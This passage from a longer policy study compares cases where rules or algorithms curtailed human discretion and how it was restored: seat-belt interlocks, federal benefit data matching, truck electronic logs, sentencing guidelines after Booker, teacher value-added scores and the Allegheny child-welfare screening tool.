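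The board could find only one study of interlocks that NHTSA had funded beforehand, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, on about half of trips in cars with a buzzer, and on 56% in cars with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant, so the study gave no clear reason to prefer the interlock. It also showed a risk of tampering, because a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car, and owners are much freer to do that than renters.

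The interlock kept drivers from idling the engine or moving the car a few yards without buckling up, and its sensors were unreliable. Jerry Mashaw, a historian of car safety regulation, told Roos (*When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire*, 2020) that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre". A 1974 column on Phyllis Schlafly's website, *auto seat belts*, objected on principle, arguing that people who wanted expensive safety devices should be able to buy them and others should be free to take their chances. A device for defeating the interlock was on sale by the spring of 1974, when NHTSA's chief lawyer, Lawrence Schneider (*FMVSS INTERPRETATION*, 1974), answered a congressman's query about it.

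Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire congressman, sponsored the interlock ban, according to Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974). The House passed it in August 1974 by 339 votes to 49. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* noted that few members seemed to realise the amendment would also stop the government from making air bags compulsory. The final law, of 27 October 1974, was a compromise that let the Department of Transportation require air bags if Congress did not object within 60 days. But no safety standard could require an interlock or a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds, or accept either as a way of complying.

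The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) contains the agencies' advice to President Ford. The National Transportation Safety Board disliked the ban and expected a "loss of safety benefit", but thought the rest of the bill outweighed that loss. The Department of Transportation called the section the best compromise it could get. It also drafted a signing statement for the president that urged people to keep wearing belts because doing so could save more than 10,000 lives a year.

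The law also helped people who already owned a car with an interlock. It barred garages and dealers from removing required safety equipment but exempted interlocks and buzzers. Senator Thomas Eagleton wrote to NHTSA in November 1974, and the agency confirmed that it had no regulations on disconnecting them.

### What the interlock did, and what its repeal cost

The better studies came out after Congress had decided. One, published in 1975, was based on observations of drivers at 138 sites in and around six cities. Among drivers of 1974 models with interlocks, 59% wore a belt, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 models with buzzers. In NHTSA's own survey in 19 cities, the figures were about 67% and 28%.

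People with newer cars may have been more willing to wear belts anyway, but this cannot explain much of the gap. In the 1975 study, belt use in 1972 cars was 25% with a buzzer and 23% without one, so neither the buzzer nor an extra model year made much difference. The interlock clearly raised belt use at first, but its effect shrank as people disconnected it. By about 1977, belt use across all cars was only about 20%, according to an NHTSA survey reported in Automotive Fleet.

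Congress replaced the seat-belt interlock, which worked but annoyed people, with a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. The new reminder didn't annoy people, but it had little effect on belt use. NHTSA tested it on rental cars leaving Phoenix airport, where 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, against 12.8% of those without it. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for the eight-second limit.

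Nobody measured how many people died because of the repeal. In the early 2000s NHTSA estimated, in a figure cited by the National Academies, that each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 250 lives a year. If that had also been true in the 1970s, a lasting gain of 30 points across all cars would have saved about 7,500 lives a year. The real loss must have been smaller, at least for some years, because only new cars had interlocks and many owners were disabling them. A tenth of that gain would still have saved hundreds of lives a year.

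The law also barred regulators from requiring a milder measure, a chime lasting more than eight seconds, although manufacturers were free to fit one. Most were wary of doing so after what had happened in 1974. Ford eventually introduced a reminder that repeated for up to five minutes, and an early study in Oklahoma found belt use 7% higher than in comparable Fords without it. In 2004 the National Academies' committee advised Congress to lift the eight-second limit but saw no pressing need to let NHTSA require interlocks again.

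Congress did roughly this in a transport law of July 2012. The United States Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* (2013) gives the wording before and after. Under the old text, a standard could not "require or allow" compliance by interlock or long buzzer. From 1 October 2012, the section prohibited only standards that required an interlock. NHTSA could now require a persistent reminder, after almost 38 years in which it could not, and could accept an interlock that a manufacturer chose to fit.

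By then almost every state required drivers by law to wear a belt. New York had passed the first such law in the mid-1980s. Observed belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to 75% in 2002, which the National Academies attribute largely to these laws and their enforcement. Drivers can still break a belt law and risk a fine, and in many states the police could not stop a car for that reason alone. The correction of 1974 therefore lasted for the interlock itself, but the states later achieved much of the interlock's purpose by a method that people would tolerate.

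### The argument over cars that detect drunk drivers

A similar dispute has been running since 2021, when Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The final rule was due in November 2024. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, says the agency knows of no product on the market that can do this accurately without making the driver take a test.

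Accuracy matters more for drunk-driving sensors than it did for seat-belt interlocks, because a driver could satisfy an interlock by buckling up, while a sober driver whom a sensor misreads as drunk may be unable to do anything about it. NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and drunk drivers missed. That estimate looks low, since one error in a thousand over the 227 billion trips it cites would be 227 million errors. Stopping a car already in traffic would also create dangers. The argument for the technology is that 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit.

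Opponents in Congress have tried to stop the rule before anyone has driven a car that complies with it. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off the rule's funding, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). In May, Burlison's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (2026) proposed to repeal the mandate. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a spending bill that would block money for the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026).

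Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) objected that the amendment would permit study of the technology instead of requiring a rule. It also rejected the phrase "kill switch", because the 2021 law does not authorise anyone to shut down a car remotely. The Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* argues that other ways of reducing drunk driving are more cost-effective. Fix (2026) reported in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a critical column from late October, that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule.

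### Matching payrolls against benefit files

Drivers encountered the seat-belt interlock every time they started the car, but people on welfare might not know that a government computer was comparing their records until their payments stopped.

Benefit data matching began to spread rapidly in 1977, when the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare began Project Match. The project compared the federal payroll with state welfare rolls to find employees who were claiming benefits without declaring their wages. A computer searched for Social Security numbers that appeared in both files. Each match, or "hit", was only a lead, because a low-paid employee might be entitled to some benefit, the job might have ended before the claim began, or a clerk might have mistyped a digit.

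The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stopped agencies from disclosing personal records without consent, but it made an exception for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected. Lawyers at the Civil Service Commission at first doubted that payroll records could go to welfare investigators under this exception. The government went ahead anyway, and the exception became the usual justification for data matching.

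In *Computer Matching Is a Serious Threat to Individual Rights* (1984), the civil liberties lawyer John Shattuck described how data matching could lead to a wrong decision about benefits. Massachusetts had compared its benefit rolls with bank accounts to find people whose savings were over the limit. The state moved to end Medicaid for one woman it identified, who lived in a nursing home. Part of her money was in a certificate of deposit set aside for her funeral, which the rules allowed her to keep. The bank's figure was correct, but the file did not show what the money was for, so the state wrongly concluded that she was ineligible.

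Officials had reason to like matching because it was cheap and some claimants were hiding income. Richard Kusserow, the department's inspector general, defended it as a way to root out fraud and waste. Congress therefore decided to regulate it. Senator William Cohen of Maine led the effort, and Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in October 1988, after a correction lag of eleven years.

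A hypothetical case illustrates the procedure. A disabled woman receives Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for people with very little money, and a payroll file lists $3,000 in wages under her Social Security number.

1. Before any comparison, the two agencies must sign an agreement that states its purpose, its legal basis, the savings they expect and how they will check the results. A board of senior officials in each federal agency involved, called a Data Integrity Board, has to approve it. The agreement runs for up to 18 months, with a possible extension of a year, and the public gets notice in the Federal Register.
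2. When the computer finds the wages, the benefit agency may not yet reduce or stop the woman's payment. An official must first verify the information independently. The Act names three things to check where they apply: the amount, whether she actually had the money for her own use, and when she had it.
3. If the employer's records show that she earned the wages before she claimed, the matter should end there. If they still seem to count against her, the agency must send her a notice that sets out its findings and tells her how to contest them.
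4. She then has as long to answer as the benefit programme's rules allow, or 30 days if they set no period. Only after that can the agency cut the payment, and she keeps her ordinary right of appeal.

The second step gives an official back the job of judging what a record means, and the next two let the claimant explain before she loses any money. It matters when someone had the income. Australia's Robodebt scheme later raised false debts by spreading annual income evenly over the year.

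The Act has gaps. Amendments in 1990 let a Data Integrity Board waive independent verification for some simple data about benefits that another agency has paid, if the board is highly confident that the data are accurate. In 2016 Congress exempted matches by inspectors general, the officials whose job is to look for fraud. The boards also have a poor record. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 1993 that the Act had done little to improve decisions about which matches to run. Its successor found in 2014 that agencies were still applying the Act inconsistently. Both reports deal mainly with the first step, so they do not show how carefully officials check individual hits.

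### Data sharing after 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos" and share unclassified records with each other, as far as the law allowed. The 1988 Act remained in force, but its use in the lawsuits that followed was limited because much of the new sharing had purposes outside the Act's definition of a matching programme. That definition covers comparisons about federal benefits, debts owed under benefit programmes, and federal staff and payroll records.

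In one example, the health department gave immigration authorities data on people enrolled in Medicaid, and a group of states sued. In August 2025 a federal judge in California blocked the use of those states' data for immigration enforcement, mainly because the government had not properly explained its change of policy. In December he allowed the authorities to receive basic details, such as addresses, starting in January 2026. The people affected might be deported, which is far worse than having a payment reduced. But the duty to verify and give notice does not obviously apply when an agency uses a list to find someone rather than to check eligibility for a benefit.

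Voter rolls raise the same problem. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security expanded SAVE, a system built to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits, so that states could run voters' details in bulk against Social Security records. The League of Women Voters sued, and in November a judge in Washington declined to suspend the changes while the case continued, although she doubted they were lawful.

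The Social Security Administration was also in court over access to its records by staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The Supreme Court allowed the access in June 2025 while the case continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the trial court that a DOGE staff member at the agency had signed a "voter data agreement" with an advocacy group without following the agency's procedures for approving data exchanges. The first step of the 1988 procedure depends on officials submitting a proposed exchange for approval, which a person with direct access to the database can skip.

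### Electronic logs in trucks

A long-haul truck driver in the United States may usually drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and must then take 10 hours off. For decades drivers recorded their own hours in paper logbooks, which many of them called "comic books". Most were paid by the mile and earned little or nothing while waiting at a loading dock, so they had a reason to record fewer hours than they worked.

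An electronic logging device connects to a truck's engine and records driving time whenever the truck moves. It took away drivers' ability to falsify their logs, but also some choices that had made the rules bearable. Previously, a driver who reached the driving limit ten minutes from a safe parking place could drive on and adjust the record, although the rules did not permit this, so it was never discretion in law.

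Employers' use of the logging device threatened a choice that drivers legally had. The law sets maximum driving hours, but a tired driver may stop sooner, and must stop if too tired to drive safely. Once a dispatcher could see that a parked driver had three hours left, the driver might have to argue for a rest.

In a 1988 truck safety law, Congress said that if the government required monitoring devices, it had to ensure that employers did not use them to harass drivers, although employers could use them to monitor productivity. The clause had little effect until 2010, when the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration ordered electronic recorders for companies with bad records of complying with limits on working hours. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association and three drivers challenged the rule.

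The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule in August 2011. The agency said it had dealt with harassment when it considered drivers' privacy. The court answered that these were different problems, because a company could harass a driver with information it was entitled to have. The agency had not asked what harassment would look like, how often it already happened or whether the recorders would make it worse. This failure was enough to annul the whole rule, so the judges did not decide whether the devices were an unconstitutional search.

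The drivers had won a delay and a second hearing for their complaint. In July 2012 Congress required electronic logs for most drivers who had to keep records, in the same transport law that relaxed the interlock ban, and it repeated the instruction about harassment. The agency's new rule of December 2015 contained several safeguards:

- A company may not use the device's information to put pressure on a driver when it knows, or should know, that this would make the driver break the hours rules or drive while ill or tired. It can face a fine for doing so.
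- A driver can complain to the agency in writing within 90 days.
- Drivers can see their own records and add notes. If a company wants to change an entry, the driver has to confirm the change, and nobody can turn recorded driving time into rest.
- A driver in the sleeper berth can mute the device or turn it down.

The association sued again and lost in 2016, when the same court accepted the definition of harassment. Under that narrow definition, a dispatcher who repeatedly wakes a driver without causing a breach of the hours or fatigue rules has probably not harassed the driver. Most drivers had to use the devices from December 2017.

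### In the cab and the dispatch office

The sociologist Karen Levy began fieldwork on these devices in 2011, when many large companies had already adopted them voluntarily. For *Data Driven* (2023) and earlier articles, she spent time at truck stops, trade shows and trucking firms, and interviewed drivers, managers and inspectors. She found that companies seldom bought a device only to keep a legal log. The devices also reported speed, braking, fuel use and location. Some firms ranked drivers on these figures in front of their colleagues or brought drivers' families into bonus schemes.

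Electronic logs changed arguments between drivers and dispatchers. A driver used to know things the office did not, such as the weather, the queue at the dock and his own tiredness. Dispatchers now had their own record, which made it easier to question a driver's account and push him to use the hours he had left. Some drivers still resisted by tampering with the equipment, and others worked with dispatchers to get around the limits. Roadside inspectors sometimes found the screens awkward to read and waved the truck through, so a sticker announcing an electronic log could help a driver whose truck did not have one.

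Fieldwork of this kind shows how pressure works but does not measure how common it is. Before issuing the 2015 rule, the agency surveyed drivers and concluded that those with electronic logs did not report more harassment over their hours than those with paper logs. The survey is compatible with Levy's account because dispatchers could also harass drivers by telephone, and many of the practices she describes fall outside the legal definition of harassment.

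The safety benefit was smaller than supporters had hoped. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared carriers before and after the mandate. Violations of the hours rules fell, especially among small companies that had not used the devices before. Accidents did not clearly fall, and unsafe driving such as speeding increased at those small companies. Some drivers apparently tried to cover the same distance faster because they could no longer alter their logged hours.

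The more useful correction may have been a change to the hours rules. In 2020 the agency let drivers divide their rest more flexibly and work up to two hours longer in unexpectedly bad weather or traffic. This legalized some of the choices drivers used to make informally, without changing the logging device.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Seat-belt interlock | Computer matching | Electronic truck logs |
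|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at stake | Driving without a belt | Explaining one's circumstances before losing a benefit | Deciding when to stop and rest |
| Who forced the change | Car owners, through Congress | Civil liberties advocates and a few members of Congress | A drivers' association, through a court |
| Form of the correction | Ban on requiring the device | Verification, notice and time to reply | Limits on how employers use the data |
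| Correction lag | 14 months | 11 years | 27 years, from the first federal rule allowing recorders in 1988 to the safeguards of 2015 |
| Main weakness | Cost lives, and also blocked milder reminders | Covers only certain purposes | Narrow definition of harassment |

The strength of the correction did not follow the seriousness of the harm. Having to buckle a belt is minor compared with losing Medicaid in a nursing home, yet car owners got a ban on the interlock requirement, while benefit claimants got only procedural protections. Interlocks annoyed a large part of the voting public at once, and removing them cost the government almost nothing. Data matching saved public money, and few politicians feared the people it harmed. Truck drivers were fewer than car owners but better organised than welfare claimants, and they could rely on a clause already in the statute, which gave the court its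 ground for striking down the 2010 rule.

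## Natural experiments: sentencing tables, teacher scores and child-welfare screening

To find out how people use discretion they have regained, researchers have to compare similar cases decided with more and less discretion, but the available cases often differ in other ways. If a court's harshest judge also hears its worst crimes, a simple comparison of sentences can't separate the judge's effect from that of the crimes.

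Many American federal courthouses assign criminal cases to judges at random, to share out the work and to stop lawyers from picking a judge. Over enough cases, every judge in a courthouse should see a similar mix of defendants, so lasting differences in their sentences come from the judges themselves. If those differences grow after a change in the law gives judges more freedom, the new freedom is a plausible cause.

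It is only plausible, because other things may have changed in the same years, and a random draw doesn't protect against that. It also doesn't stop people earlier in the process from reacting. For example, a prosecutor who expects a lenient judge can file a heavier charge, and the judge then faces a different case.

### A sentence from a table

Until the late 1980s a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the statutory maximum. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) cites a 1974 study in which a defendant who got three years from one judge would have got twenty from another. In 1984 Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines took effect in November 1987. The guidelines were an algorithm on paper in which the judge applied rules to reach one of 43 offence levels and one of six criminal-history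 categories, then looked up the range of months in a grid. The grid has 258 boxes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026).

Suppose a man brandishes a gun in a robbery, admits his guilt and has two criminal-history points from an earlier conviction. An overview from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023) gives the steps:

1. Robbery has a base level of 20.
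2. Brandishing a firearm adds 5 levels, which makes 25.
3. Accepting responsibility for the crime can take off 2, which leaves 23.
4. His two points put him in criminal-history category II.

In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), level 23 and category II meet at 51 to 63 months.

Before 2005 the judge had to choose a sentence within that twelve-month range unless the case had some unusual feature, which the judge had to explain in writing. Prosecutors had more discretion because they chose the charge, which usually determined the base level. Since 2003 a judge has also needed a request from the prosecutor before taking off a third level for an early guilty plea, which in this case would lower the range to 46 to 57 months.

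The gun illustrates the constitutional problem with the system. Without it, the man's level would be 18, and his range in category II would be 30 to 37 months. A judge could find that he had brandished it even if no jury had considered the question, and the guidelines then required at least 51 months, 14 more than the top of the lower range. In *United States v. Booker*, in January 2005, the Supreme Court held that this violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial. The Court struck out the provision that made the guidelines mandatory rather than requiring juries to make such findings.

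Judges still have to work out the guideline range and take it into account, but they may now sentence outside it. They regained this discretion just over 17 years after the guidelines took effect, through a dispute that was mainly about juries. Two decisions in December 2007 extended it. In *Gall*, the Court told appeal courts to defer more to a trial judge who had left the range, and in *Kimbrough* it let judges leave the range because they disagreed with the Commission's policy.

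### How far judges moved apart

The guidelines had modestly reduced the differences between judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith, as summarised by Yang, estimated that the expected gap between judges fell from 17% of sentence length (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93.

To find out whether *Booker* had undone this, Yang first had to identify the judge behind each sentence, because the Commission removes that information from its data. Yang matched the Commission's records to another set that did identify judges, using details such as the month, the offence and the length of the sentence. Yang then checked whether each courthouse assigned cases at random. If it did, its judges should have had defendants of similar average age, with similar shares who were male, Black or without a high-school degree. Yang dropped the courthouses that failed this test, which left 270,334 cases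 in 163 courthouses from 2000 to 2009.

Yang measures the spread between judges as a standard deviation. This is roughly the extra time a defendant gets from a judge harsher than five-sixths of judges, compared with an average judge in the same courthouse.

| Period | Rules in force | Spread, all prison sentences | Spread, cases with no mandatory-minimum charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000 – Apr 2003 | Mandatory guidelines, deferential appeal courts | 2.6 months | 1.6 months |
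| May 2003 – Jan 2005 | Mandatory guidelines, strict appeal courts | almost 4 months | 3.2 months |
| Jan 2005 – Nov 2007 | Advisory guidelines | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |
| Dec 2007 – Sep 2009 | Advisory guidelines, deferential appeal courts | 5.3 months | 3.3 months |

The spread doubled over the decade. Yang attributes this to *Booker* and the decisions that followed it, but about half the increase came before *Booker*, just when Congress had tightened control over judges through the PROTECT Act of 2003. In cases with no mandatory-minimum charge, where judges had the most freedom, the spread at the end of the decade was almost the same as just before *Booker*. The ruling clearly changed what judges did, since sentences below the range jumped immediately afterwards. It probably also let judges differ more from one another, but it can't account for the whole doubling. Yang also points to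 prosecutors, who applied mandatory minimums unevenly.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission later compared judges who sat in the same city, using over 140,000 cases from 30 cities. Criminal Legal News' *If You're Unlucky or Black, Your Prison Sentence Could Be 63 Percent* reports that the differences between judges grew in 25 of those cities after *Booker*. The Commission found that the growth slowed after 2011 but that the differences generally persisted. In 2021 TRAC, the research project that also compared asylum judges, looked at the median prison sentence of each judge in 159 courthouses. In seven courthouses all the judges had the same median, and in five the highest and lowest medians were more than 60 months apart. Medians are a crude measure because they don't account for the details of cases, but chance seems unlikely to explain a gap of five years.

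In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal district judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory one. The judges had a stake in the answer, because the advisory system gives them more discretion.

According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, 51.5% of sentences in fiscal 2025 fell within the range, up from 41.9% in 2022. Much of this apparent return to the table depends on which kinds of case reach the courts. Immigration cases made up over a third of the 2025 total, and judges sentenced within the range in 69.8% of them, compared with about 40% of all other cases and 29% of drug trafficking cases. Judges went below the range without the prosecution's support in about 19% of all cases, which is probably the best measure of how much they use the freedom *Booker* gave them.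 They went above it in nearly 5%.

Judges used to have to consider a long list of approved reasons for "departing" from the range before they could weigh the case as a whole. The National Law Review notes that they had come to rely far less on this list than on their own weighing of the factors in the sentencing statute. In November 2025 the Commission changed the formal procedure to match this practice, cutting it from three steps to two.

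### Black and white defendants

It is harder to establish whether the new freedom also widened the gap between Black and white defendants. Courts can assign judges at random but not race, so researchers have to adjust for differences between cases, and they disagree about which differences to adjust for. Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012), in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, point out that theory can't settle the question either, because a biased judge could use more discretion to treat Black defendants worse, while a fair one could use it to offset a prosecutor's bias.

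In 2010 the Sentencing Commission reported that the sentencing gap between otherwise similar Black and white men had risen from 5.5% before *Booker* to 23.3% after *Booker* and the later decisions. It compared defendants with the same guideline range. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, objected that the range itself results from earlier choices about charges, plea bargains and facts. If a prosecutor charges only the Black man of two similar suspects with an offence that carries a mandatory minimum, and the judge then gives each man the lowest sentence available, the Commission's method will show no gap.

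Starr and Rehavi followed cases from arrest to sentence and compared people arrested for similar offences with similar criminal histories. In non-drug cases from 2007 to 2009, Black men received sentences about 10% longer than white men did. Prosecutors' decisions to bring mandatory-minimum charges accounted for at least half of this gap and possibly all of it. Prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to bring such a charge against a Black defendant as against a white one.

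To isolate the effect of *Booker*, Starr and Rehavi looked for a sudden break in the trend in January 2005, reasoning that biased judges would have begun using their freedom at once. The gap did not jump, and may have narrowed a little. Commission staff replied that this approach neglected the guideline range, which is central to what a judge does in practice. In *On Estimating Disparity and Inferring Causation* (2013), Starr and Rehavi repeated the test with controls close to the Commission's own. All four versions of the estimate pointed towards a narrower gap, though only one was statistically significant.

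*Free at Last?* (Yang, 2012) reached the opposite conclusion. After *Booker*, Black defendants received sentences almost two months longer than those of comparable white defendants, and the racial gap nearly doubled. Yang found that the increase appeared after appeal courts became more deferential, so it may have been too gradual for a test built around a single month to detect. But a gradual change is also harder to attribute to a court ruling, as Starr and Rehavi acknowledge. They call *Booker* a poor natural experiment because it changed the law for every serious federal case at once and left no comparison group.

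The average racial gap could also stay stable while individual judges moved in different directions. *Racial Disparities in Criminal Sentencing Vary Considerably across Federal Judges* (Goldrosen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) analysed 380,000 sentences from 2006 to 2019 and found that the racial gap varied from judge to judge. *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang) used random assignment to compare judges by the party of the president who appointed them. The gap between Black and other defendants was 3.0 months larger under Republican appointees than under Democratic ones, and this difference grew when judges had more discretion. On this evidence, *Booker* made a defendant's treatment depend more on the judge, whatever its effect on the average gap.

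When judges have little discretion, prosecutors' discretion can also cause disparities. In 2010 Congress raised the amount of crack cocaine that triggers a ten-year minimum from 50 to 280 grams. *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2022) found that cases then began to cluster at exactly 280 grams, and the increase was disproportionately large for Black and Hispanic defendants.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023) most recently put the sentencing gap between Black and white men at 13.4% for fiscal 2017 to 2021, down from 19.1% for 2012 to 2016, but it also updated its method, so the fall may not be real. Among men sent to prison the gap was only 4.7%, so much of the remaining disparity lies in who gets probation. *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023) found that demographic factors and elements of the guidelines accounted for nearly 17 months of a raw gap of about 19 months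 between Black and white defendants. Starr and Rehavi's objection applies here too, because a guideline element can explain a gap statistically and still be one of its causes.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

A defendant's lawyer can redo the sentencing table's arithmetic and object to a mistake, but teachers in Houston, Texas, could not do the same with the scores that put their jobs at risk.

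A value-added score estimates how much a teacher has contributed to pupils' test results. A statistical model uses pupils' earlier scores to predict this year's. If a class is predicted to average 70 and averages 73, the teacher gets credit for some or all of the three extra points. This is fairer than ranking teachers on raw results, which mostly reflect how strong the pupils already were. But one class is a small sample, so a few pupils having a bad day can change the score. In New York, Sheri Lederman went from 14 points out of 20 to 1 out of 20 in a single year, although her pupils had done about as well as before. A state judge set the second score aside in 2016.

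These scores took discretion mainly from head teachers, who had judged their staff by watching lessons and had rated nearly all of them satisfactory. From 2009 the Obama administration's Race to the Top grants favoured states that linked teacher evaluations to pupils' progress, and from 2011 states had to make this link to escape some penalties under the existing school law.

Houston's school district bought its teacher scores from a software company, SAS, which treated the method as a trade secret. The teachers' union sued, and its expert could not reproduce the scores with the limited access the company allowed. In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, let part of the case go to trial. He rejected the argument that the scores were too irrational for a government to use. But a teacher facing dismissal has a right to a fair procedure, and he found that these teachers had no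 meaningful way to verify their scores. The model calculated all the scores together, so an error in one teacher's score could affect everybody else's. The district had also said that it would not rerun the analysis to correct a single score, because this would change the others.

Smith thought a public employer that could not explain a score should stop using it for dismissals. He did not think the company had to reveal its secrets. The parties settled that October, before a trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that the teachers could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The settlement bound only the parties, so teachers elsewhere could cite the case but gained no right from it.

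Congress had already made a broader correction in December 2015, six years after Race to the Top began. The Every Student Succeeds Act barred the federal education secretary from dictating how states evaluate teachers. States could again decide whether to use the scores, and some kept them. The National Council on Teacher Quality, which favours using evidence of pupils' progress, counted 15 states that required it in evaluations in 2009 and 43 in 2015. The number fell to 34 by 2019 and 30 by 2022.

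*Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2021) found that the reforms states later backed away from had, on average, no effect on pupils' results. States had adopted the reforms in different years, so the study compared states that had already changed with states that had not yet done so. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain in test scores as small as 0.015 of a standard deviation. A 2018 RAND evaluation of a large programme funded by the Gates Foundation, which covered three school districts and four charter-school groups, also found no clear improvement in pupils' results.

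One explanation is that the scores never constrained head teachers much. *Revisiting The Widget Effect* (Kraft and Gilmour, 2017) found that in most of the states it examined, evaluators still rated fewer than 1% of teachers unsatisfactory. Evaluations usually combined test growth with classroom observation, so a generous observation rating could offset a poor growth score.

Washington, D.C. had a stricter system, which dismissed teachers with repeated low ratings and paid large bonuses for high ones. Dee and Wyckoff (2015) compared teachers just above and just below the cut-off for a warning. Those below it were more likely to leave, and those who stayed improved. Cullen, Koedel and Parsons (2021) found that Houston's evaluation system led more of the weakest teachers to leave, but not enough to make a meaningful difference to pupils' achievement.

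Dropping the requirement probably did pupils little harm in most states. This is an inference from what happened when the scores were introduced, and it may not hold in places that used them as Washington did.

### Call workers and the wrong risk scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, limited its child-welfare staff's discretion but never removed it completely. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which used government records to predict whether a child would later be taken from home or become the subject of another report. The worker saw one score for the whole family, from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more for any child, the screen also showed a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's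 approval not to investigate.

For some time the tool miscalculated certain scores because a faulty database query returned zeros for parts of a family's history. A family with a long record could look as if it had none. The fault therefore showed workers false scores, which researchers could not ethically have done as an experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores. The study covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out those that the law required the county to investigate.

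Workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among families whose correct score would have qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also noticed many of the errors in the displayed scores. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate nearly 60% of those whose real score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings mostly supported these decisions. Of the families they visited in this group, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

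Workers were less successful when the tool overstated the risk. They investigated 66% of all families with the mandatory label and a smaller share, 57%, of those given it by mistake, so most of the wrongly labelled families still got a visit. Perhaps some of them needed one for reasons the tool did not measure. The label, and the need to ask a supervisor, may also have led workers to investigate families they would otherwise have left alone.

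De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers caught as many errors as they did because they could hear the caller's account, could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was not, and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The study could not show whether people hired later would do as well, and laboratory studies of human oversight are often less encouraging. Most of the errors were also small, and they affected families with particular kinds of record rather than families at random.

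Even so, the study could test whether workers departed from the displayed score more often when it was wrong, because each report also had a correctly calculated score. Sentencing research cannot do this, because a sentence has no correct value to compare it with. When two judges give different sentences for the same crime, one may have noticed something that the table leaves out, or may simply be harsher. The wider spread after *Booker* therefore shows that the inconsistency Congress had tried to remove returned, but not how many of the new sentences were better or worse than the old ones.

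Later work on the Allegheny tool supports the value of overrides but also shows their limits. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions and estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, which workers' decisions reduced to 9%. The 20% figure comes from a simulation, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone.

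Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed the workers. They found that workers used what they had heard on the call to correct for things the tool could not account for, but had been told little about how it worked. Some also felt pressure not to disagree with it too often. Such pressure could gradually reduce workers' discretion even if they kept the formal right to override the tool.

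*The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, 2023) instead examined the choices made by the tool's designers. Some inputs recorded whether a person had ever appeared in certain county systems, such as juvenile probation, so an appearance stayed in a family's data however long ago it happened. Call workers could disregard the score in individual cases, but only the county and the tool's designers could change its inputs.

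## Controlled experiments: reorganised work, blocked prescriptions and human override

The evidence on judges and call workers came from a court ruling and a software fault, neither of which was planned as an experiment. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose who gets discretion, ideally at random. They have tested whether an employer can give workers back control of their work, what happens when a computer takes a choice away from doctors, and whether people who can override a system do so at the right times.

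### A self-directing section at Rushton

Rushton was a coal mine in central Pennsylvania with about 180 employees. In 1973 the presidents of the company and the United Mine Workers agreed to try a new way of organising the work, and either side could end the trial on request. Eric Trist, who had studied the Durham longwalls, led the outside researchers who helped design it.

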